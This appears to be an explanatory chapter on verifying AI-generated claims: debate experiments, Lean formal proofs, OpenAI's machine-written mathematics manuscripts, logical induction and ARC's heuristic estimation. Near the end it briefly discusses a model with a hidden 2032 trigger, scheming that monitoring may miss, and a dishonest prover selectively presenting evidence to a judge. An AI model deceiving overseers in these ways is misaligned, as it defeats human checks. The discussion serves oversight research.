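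About half of the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment began with a false general belief about the topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged (51.3% to 48.8%). When people were asked about a related statement instead of the one debated, the increase from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant, so the claim that the benefit carries over is weakly supported.

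Among model judges with no induced false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that people are better judges of debates in general.

Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge read no more than about 600 words. The statements concerned facts such as whether a market for supersonic flights existed, and the judge could decide between them without following a long chain of reasoning.

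Carro and colleagues also tried panels of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining verdicts significantly improved the model panels. When similar models discussed a case, a minority with the right answer changed its answer more often than a minority with the wrong one. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

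## Formal proofs and machine-written mathematics

A small program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, because each step must follow one of a fixed set of logical rules. A language model isn't needed to judge the proof. Lean, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues used to verify their debate theorem, is a proof assistant, a system for writing and checking such proofs. A language model that accepts one bad step in a thousand is of little use on a million-step argument, but a correct rule-checker is equally reliable however long the proof is.

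### What the checker does

This Lean proof shows that if two statements are both true, they are also both true in the opposite order:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

In the first line, p and q stand for any two statements, and h stands for a proof of "p and q". The conclusion, "q and p", comes after the last colon. The second line is the proof, and Lean works out what each part of it proves:

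1. h.right is the second half of h, so it proves q.
2. h.left is the first half, so it proves p.
3. And.intro joins two proofs in the order given, so the result proves "q and p".

This matches the conclusion, so Lean accepts the proof. If the author had put h.left first, the result would prove "p and q" and Lean would reject it, though a human reader would hardly notice the slip.

People rarely write long proofs at this level of detail. They give commands, such as one that simplifies an equation, and other software expands these into basic steps. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks those steps, so it can catch errors even if the other software has bugs or an AI system wrote the whole proof. Mario Carneiro has written a second checker, which guards against bugs in the kernel.

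A judge must also confirm that the author hasn't assumed the difficult part. Lean lets authors add axioms or write "sorry" to leave a gap for later, but it can also list everything a proof assumes.

### The cost of writing a formal proof

An ordinary proof leaves out details that its readers can fill in, but someone has to supply them all for a proof assistant such as Lean. In 2008 Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. At that rate, 300 pages would take nearly six years. Research papers may also use concepts that nobody has defined in Lean yet.

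AI systems have quickly reduced the effort this takes. The prover in OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) could solve some high-school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

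### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which he had worked on with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The text reduced the problem to a finite but very long list of calculations for computers to carry out.

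The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. After about four years, they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not certify all the calculations and were too exhausted to continue. The journal published the text in 2005 anyway.

By then, Hales had begun a project to have a computer check the whole proof, which he expected to take 20 person-years. He and his collaborators first reorganised the argument, so the computer checked a revised proof rather than the one the referees had read. They used HOL Light and Isabelle, two proof assistants older than Lean, and finished in 2014, publishing the result in 2017. The slowest part was checking several hundred inequalities, which took about 5,000 hours of processor time, or about a week on 32 processors. The formal proof removed the referees' remaining doubt about the calculations, and anyone with enough computing time can repeat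 the check.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a proof that nobody could read. It settled whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. They showed that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

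The first half has a short proof, a list of 7,824 colours, which a program can check by going through fewer than 9,500 triples. A proof of the second half has to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, and no short one is known. A program split the problem into about a million cases and solved them in two days on 800 processor cores. The written proof takes up almost 200 terabytes and would take more than 100,000 years to read at a page a minute.

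Most of its steps are simple. One step might be that if 3 and 4 are red and 12 is blue, then 13 is red. To check this, a program supposes that 13 is blue. Then 5 must also be blue, because 3, 4 and 5 can't all be red. But that makes 5, 12 and 13 all blue, which is not allowed. The proof format also permits steps that introduce abbreviations, like those Cook and Reckhow used to shorten the pigeonhole proof.

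At first, neither the program that checked the 200 terabytes nor the translation from numbers and colours into logical formulas had been verified. Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later used Coq, another proof assistant, to prove the translation correct and to repeat the check with a verified program.

### Does the statement mean what people think?

Someone still has to read the theorem. The formal version of Kepler's conjecture is about sets of points that are all at least 2 apart, which represent the centres of balls of radius 1. For every such set, there is a constant c such that any r ≥ 1 satisfies

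number of points within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

A reader has to recognise that this limits the share of space filled to π/√18 as r grows, and look up each term's definition. This is far less work than reading the proof, but no program can do it with the same certainty.

Definitions can be misleading. Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, because this simplifies many proofs. Someone might define the average effect of caffeine as the sum of the effects in all eligible studies divided by the number of those studies. If no study is eligible, Lean will accept a proof that the average effect is zero.

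Google DeepMind launched Formal Conjectures, an open collection of research problems written in Lean, in May 2025, according to Boris Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems*. Later that year, Alexeev gave the collection's formal statement of a problem by Paul Erdős to Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof in six hours, and Lean checked it in about a minute. The problem, number 124 on a widely used list, asks whether every large enough number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The version Aristotle solved counts 1 as a power of each base. Erdős and others had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper that excluded 1, and the proof did not answer it.

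The written argument can also differ from the formal one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. One of OpenAI's lemmas bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different methods.

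They also gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors and produced a valid proof. Lean accepts any proof of the theorem, so a model that keeps revising until Lean accepts will repair errors or replace the argument. A developer who used Lean's result to grade the original text would therefore mark false reasoning as correct.

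Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the Navier–Stokes paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a claim about the worst case and doesn't show that a computer cannot translate a particular paper.

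In practice, people concentrate on checking the statements. On Lean's leaderboard for AI provers, reviewers examine each new problem before accepting it, and a program verifies the solutions. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document with Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a person checking the translation into Lean would need to read 12 formal statements. The statements were listed as "agent-reviewed", so AI agents had done the checking that most needs human judgement.

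Many claims have no formal version. Lean can check the statistics in the caffeine review, but only after someone decides which studies have a clear flaw. A researcher could replace "clear flaw" with a list of exact criteria, but people would then have to judge whether the list captures what they meant. A formal check also doesn't show whether a result is new or whether the paper credits earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that mathematicians criticised the August results over academic standards.

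### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Most machine-written mathematics is still in ordinary language, so experts have to read it to judge how much is correct. Google DeepMind tested this on 700 problems marked "open" in an online database of questions posed by Erdős. A research agent built on the company's Gemini model wrote the solutions, an AI checker screened them, and mathematicians graded the remaining ones.

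| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that passed the AI checker | 212 |
| Solutions that people graded | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 |

The graders rejected 137 of the 200 solutions as fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid proofs of something other than the intended problem, usually because a loose reading had made the problem easy. Only 6.5% of the graded solutions were useful, which illustrates that when correct arguments are rare, few of the accepted ones are correct. Lean would have caught the 137 flawed proofs, but not the other 50 if the formal statements had followed the same loose readings.

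*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the team counted five of the 13 as seemingly new and found earlier solutions to the other eight in the literature. It also warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions the team only located and because nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" in this database roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched for a published solution and didn't find one. Such a search can miss a lot of existing work. After GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced formal proofs for several of the problems in January 2026, problem 397 turned out to come from a 2012 Chinese team selection test, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

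Developers can avoid much of the grading by asking for Lean proofs from the start. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al.) describes the first large-scale test of this approach on open problems.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question about how hard it is to find approximate answers to certain problems, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

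About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics papers have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that some of the results without formal proofs might contain errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification. These figures differ slightly, perhaps because they count different things.

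The first errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. The company said its own audit had found the problems, while later coverage credited outside experts. The three withdrawn papers were among those without Lean proofs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

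A short search of reports up to the end of November found no completed independent review of any particular result, though it didn't cover all 372 families one by one. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the outside advisory group that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings and left mathematicians to assess the release. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

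Some of the papers are hard to review because they are badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. She asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". Language models often reject correct research-level proofs, so this reply doesn't refute the result. Peter Woit of Columbia University wrote in *Slopocalypse* that some of the proofs are wrong, but did not identify them.

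Mowshowitz argues that the proofs must be fairly reliable, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few mistakes have surfaced. This is good evidence for papers that specialists have read closely, but much weaker evidence for papers that their expert readers can't follow.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released the model's output for two of them but not the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

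### Producing and checking

Generating these proofs costs little. The tokens used to find the ten August results cost about $2,000 in total at OpenAI's prices, according to the company's figures in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. If each of the 372 families in October took three hours, the successful attempts used about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. Failed attempts would add to this, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not publish the computation used for each problem.

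Human reading is much slower. Even at one week per family, a specialist would need more than seven years to review all 372. Specialists can divide the work, but each can judge only a small part of it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

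Formalising and verifying the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours, about a fifth of the 88 hours spent finding it. If other results are similar, a developer could formalise most proofs before publishing them, and reviewers could start by checking the statements. Proofs in some fields will take more work because Lean's library lacks the definitions they need. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

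## Estimating the truth of claims that cannot be fully checked

Until someone checks the manuscripts that have no Lean proof, a mathematician can only judge how likely each result is to be true. Mathematicians already make such judgements about open problems. Many are confident that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13), although nobody has proved it. A judge with limited computation must likewise estimate the truth of any claim it cannot prove or refute.

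### Why ordinary probability theory does not help

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. You might not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss you didn't see, and looking at the coin would remove that uncertainty. Or you might know both the input and the program but not have had time to work out the result, in which case only more calculation will help.

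Probability theory handles uncertainty about an unseen coin toss better than uncertainty about the result of an unfinished calculation. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let A be the claim that 1 + 1 = 2, and B the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the digit is a 7, then B is true in every possible case, so A implies B, and B must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives B a probability of zero. A sensible estimate of 10% therefore breaks the rules, because following them requires knowing whether the digit is a 7 without calculating it.

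Some philosophers and computer scientists have suggested applying the rule only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This restriction permits an estimate of 10%, but it also permits 99% and gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Each day, a slow but reliable process publishes more theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The market sets a daily price for each sentence, and traders buy or sell at that price.

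A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. We calculate a trader's possible wealth under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the theorem appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk, and after day 10 gains 50 cents every day.

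A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If at least one of two sentences must be true, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents, buying both costs 50 cents and pays at least $1.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficient if it produces its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The estimator in prover-estimator debate had a similar goal, but it only had to avoid being exploited by one prover's bets.

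Traders must also adjust their orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise, the sentence "This sentence's price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. At any price below 50 cents it would be true and everyone would buy it, and at 50 cents or above it would be false and everyone would sell it. With gradual adjustment, there is a price at which traders neither buy nor sell.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Each day, the program combines the strategies of a growing list of traders, giving each a limited budget. It then searches for prices at which the combination can gain at most a tiny amount.

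### A far digit of π

A market can price a series of claims that certain digits of π are 7s, even when the digits are so far out that nobody can calculate them by the day they must be priced. Each share pays $1 if its claim is true. If no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, the prices approach 10 cents. If the prices kept returning to 12 cents, a trader could sell a share each time, collect 12 cents and pay out $1 on about one share in ten, for an average gain of 2 cents a share. By limiting the number of unsettled bets, the trader could keep its losses bounded while its gains grew without limit. Once someone calculates a digit, the price of that claim moves towards zero or $1.

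Every sentence's price converges, and the limiting prices obey the rules of probability, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0. Prices can also reflect a pattern long before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but it takes an enormous time to run and no one has a general proof that it always does this. The price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" on day n still approaches $1 as n grows.

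Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. But a judge who trusts a prover's track record takes a risk, because a dishonest prover could supply a million true claims and then a false one. The market might price the false claim near $1 without violating the criterion, because a trader who bet against it would make only a limited gain.

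### Why the market is not a practical checker

The guarantees allow any finite number of mistakes. Someone could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the market would still meet the criterion, since no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. A judge who needs an answer on a particular day therefore has no assurance that the price that day is reasonable.

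The judge also cannot calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, a day by which the sentence's price would be above that threshold if the sentence were provable. The prices of provable sentences eventually pass every such threshold, while the prices of unprovable ones settle below $1. The judge could then determine whether any sentence was provable by waiting and checking its price. No program can do this for all sentences of arithmetic, so no program can calculate the waiting times.

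Users also cannot direct the program's effort towards one claim, such as a disputed step in a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal" and the method as theoretically interesting but impractical. They suggest that a version with a small set of fast traders might work in a limited field, but this would need testing.

### Assuming that quantities are unrelated

A logical inductor (a market that meets the criterion) has no built-in way to identify a good argument, but it might learn to rely on a kind of argument after enough predictions based on it have proved correct. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, instead look for rules that determine how much a particular argument should change an estimate.

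Christiano and colleagues start from the presumption of independence. If we know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how the events are related, we multiply the probabilities to estimate the probability that both happen. Similarly, for two quantities X and Y, we estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. If we later learn of a relation, we revise the estimate. They call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument.

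One example, taken from the mathematician Terence Tao, is estimating how many pairs of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) there are below one million. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, which is about 1 in 14 near one million. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up over all x below one million gives about 6,247 pairs.

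But the two events are related. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is such a prime, x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3. If x is a prime above 3, it leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and a remainder of 1 makes x + 2 a multiple of 3. So x + 2 has only a 1/2 chance of not being a multiple of 3, and we multiply the estimate by (1/2)/(2/3), or 3/4. Each larger prime also lowers the estimate, but by less.

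| Relations included | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,247 |
| Division by 2 | 12,494 |
| Division by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Division by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 |
| Division by 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,541 |
| Division by every prime | 8,248 |

The actual number is 8,169, so the final estimate is about 1% too high. The first correction was valid but more than doubled the error. A further relation could still change the estimate for larger numbers, because nobody has proved that there isn't one.

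The same method can fail completely. The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Yet the method, again starting at 6,247, gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. The estimated probability accounts for chance but not for relations that we have overlooked.

Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they judged their own arguments without formal rules.

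### Looking for a general rule

The formal version of this kind of estimation would be a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the parts, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. If an argument proves that a quantity can't be negative, the estimate must not be negative. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

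Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, works through a calculation step by step and keeps track of averages and of how quantities vary together. It treats every relation it doesn't track as absent, which can lead to impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each average zero, their squares average 1, and XY and YZ both average 0.9. If nobody has worked out the average of XZ, the method takes it to be zero. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² then comes out as

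6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2,

although a square is never negative. In this case, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is a better guess for XZ and gives 0.42. When the missing relation involves more variables, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

### Estimates for neural networks

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such estimates to find rare failures in AI systems. Testing a model on random inputs is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. His team tested ways of estimating such small probabilities on language models with one to four layers.

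*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains ARC's current approach, which is to look for "mechanistic" estimates. The term has no exact definition, but the main rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose we want to know what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, and we find that 520 of the 1,000 we check do. A sampling estimate would be 52% for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimate counts the 1,000 results but leaves every unchecked number at 50%, so the overall figure hardly moves from 50%.

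ARC conjectures that for any type of network and any level of accuracy, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks. According to the summary in 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, ARC has made progress on random networks and on trained two-layer networks.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, prove a version of this for fully connected networks with random weights. They estimate a network's average output over random inputs from a known distribution. Their method, cumulant propagation, calculates the averages of the neurons' activations and the relations between them, layer by layer. Higher accuracy requires calculating relations among larger groups of neurons.

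To reach a typical error of ε on a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof applies to networks of fixed depth whose neurons compute polynomials, and only when the required error is small enough. Wu and colleagues also tested networks with four hidden layers, 256 neurons per layer and a more common type of neuron. Their method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

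These networks are untrained. Training adds structure that random weights lack, and the estimator needs that structure as advice. The ARC researcher says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

Someone might also hide the structure on purpose. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training, but has not shown that this works. Another difficulty is that no formula describes what users ask a chatbot, so ARC would have to learn this from examples.

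David Matolcsi raises another problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. An explanation of a network has limited room, and most of it should go to whatever makes the network perform well. Scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, may contribute nothing to performance, yet the explanation must include it while leaving out many other details that are irrelevant to performance. Someone who had returned to ARC claimed in a later comment that most of the post's questions had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025.

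### When someone chooses the arguments

All the corrections to the twin-prime estimate are valid, but a dishonest prover could mention only some of them. Correcting only for divisibility by 2 gives an estimate of 12,494, while correcting for divisibility by every prime except 2 gives about 4,124. A judge who knows some number theory would notice the omission, and anyone could supply the missing corrections.

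Other quantities have no short list of corrections. Suppose Alice makes a claim about the sum of 10,000 numbers, each +1 or −1 with no apparent pattern and each slow to calculate. Before seeing any of them, the judge should estimate the sum as zero, give or take about 100. Alice calculates a few thousand and shows the judge 1,000 that are +1. Each value is correct and properly raises the judge's estimate by one, bringing it to 1,000, ten times the expected variation. Alice has selected what to show, just as she would by submitting the one wrong argument in 100 that passes a check, except that here every argument is sound.

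Adding an opponent doesn't always correct the estimate. Suppose 1,000 numbers are +2 and 2,000 are −1, so they add up to zero. Alice reveals a +2 each turn, and Bob reveals a −1. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 100, and after 1,000 turns each, it is 1,000. It returns to zero only after Alice has run out and Bob has revealed the remaining 1,000 numbers. Christiano and colleagues construct an infinite sum of this kind in which the estimate grows without limit, although the true value is finite.

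They also show that knowing the range of possible values isn't enough to make the estimate settle. In one example, the quantity provably lies between −1 and 1, but a prover who chooses what to reveal can move the estimate back and forth between these bounds forever.

A judge could instead take account of how Alice chose her evidence. If the judge knows that she shows only the +1s, seeing 1,000 of them means little, because she could find that many in almost any list of 10,000. To reason this way, the judge must know her method and how far she searched. But a heuristic estimator, as Christiano and colleagues define it, makes no assumptions about where its arguments came from.

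They also consider a weaker requirement, that for any true claim and any set of misleading arguments, some reply should make the claim plausible again. The reply's maximum length would depend on the lengths of the claim and the arguments. They think some requirement of this kind is plausible, but doubt that this one fully deals with selected arguments. Even if such a reply exists, an honest debater still has to find it.

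*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This requirement would exclude some systematic biases, but probably not the one Alice causes, because an estimator with no information about her selection cannot predict its effect.

None of these remedies comes with a proof that it protects a judge from a selective prover. Wu and colleagues have a proof, but in their method a fixed rule determines which relations to track and nobody submits arguments, so the problem does not arise.

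### What an estimate certifies

A proof's validity doesn't depend on who supplied it or why. If Alice shows the judge 6,000 of the 10,000 numbers and all are +1, the sum must be at least 2,000 even if all the others are −1, and nothing Bob reveals can change that. Her first 1,000 numbers prove only that the sum is at least −8,000. The estimate of 1,000 is far higher because it is based on the assumption that the rest balance out.

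People can estimate the probability of many claims that nobody can prove. For example, SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns its input into 256 bits, and nobody can try all 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs to see whether any of them produces all zeros. If the outputs behave like independent random strings, each input has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, so the probability that at least one does is about 63%. This estimate is a reasonable basis for a bet, but finding such an input, or proving that none exists, would settle the question.

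Christiano and colleagues suspect that many true claims have no proof. For example, if a function gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no pattern and no bias towards 0, it is almost certain that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of its first N values are 1s. A proof would have to use some structure in the function, and there may be none. A judge who insists on proof could never accept such a claim. Relying on an estimate instead carries the risk that the function has a pattern nobody has found.

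Wu and colleagues proved a theorem that limits their estimator's average error over random networks, but not its error on any particular network. Even if their method estimated that a trained AI model had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, the theorem would not rule out a much higher chance.
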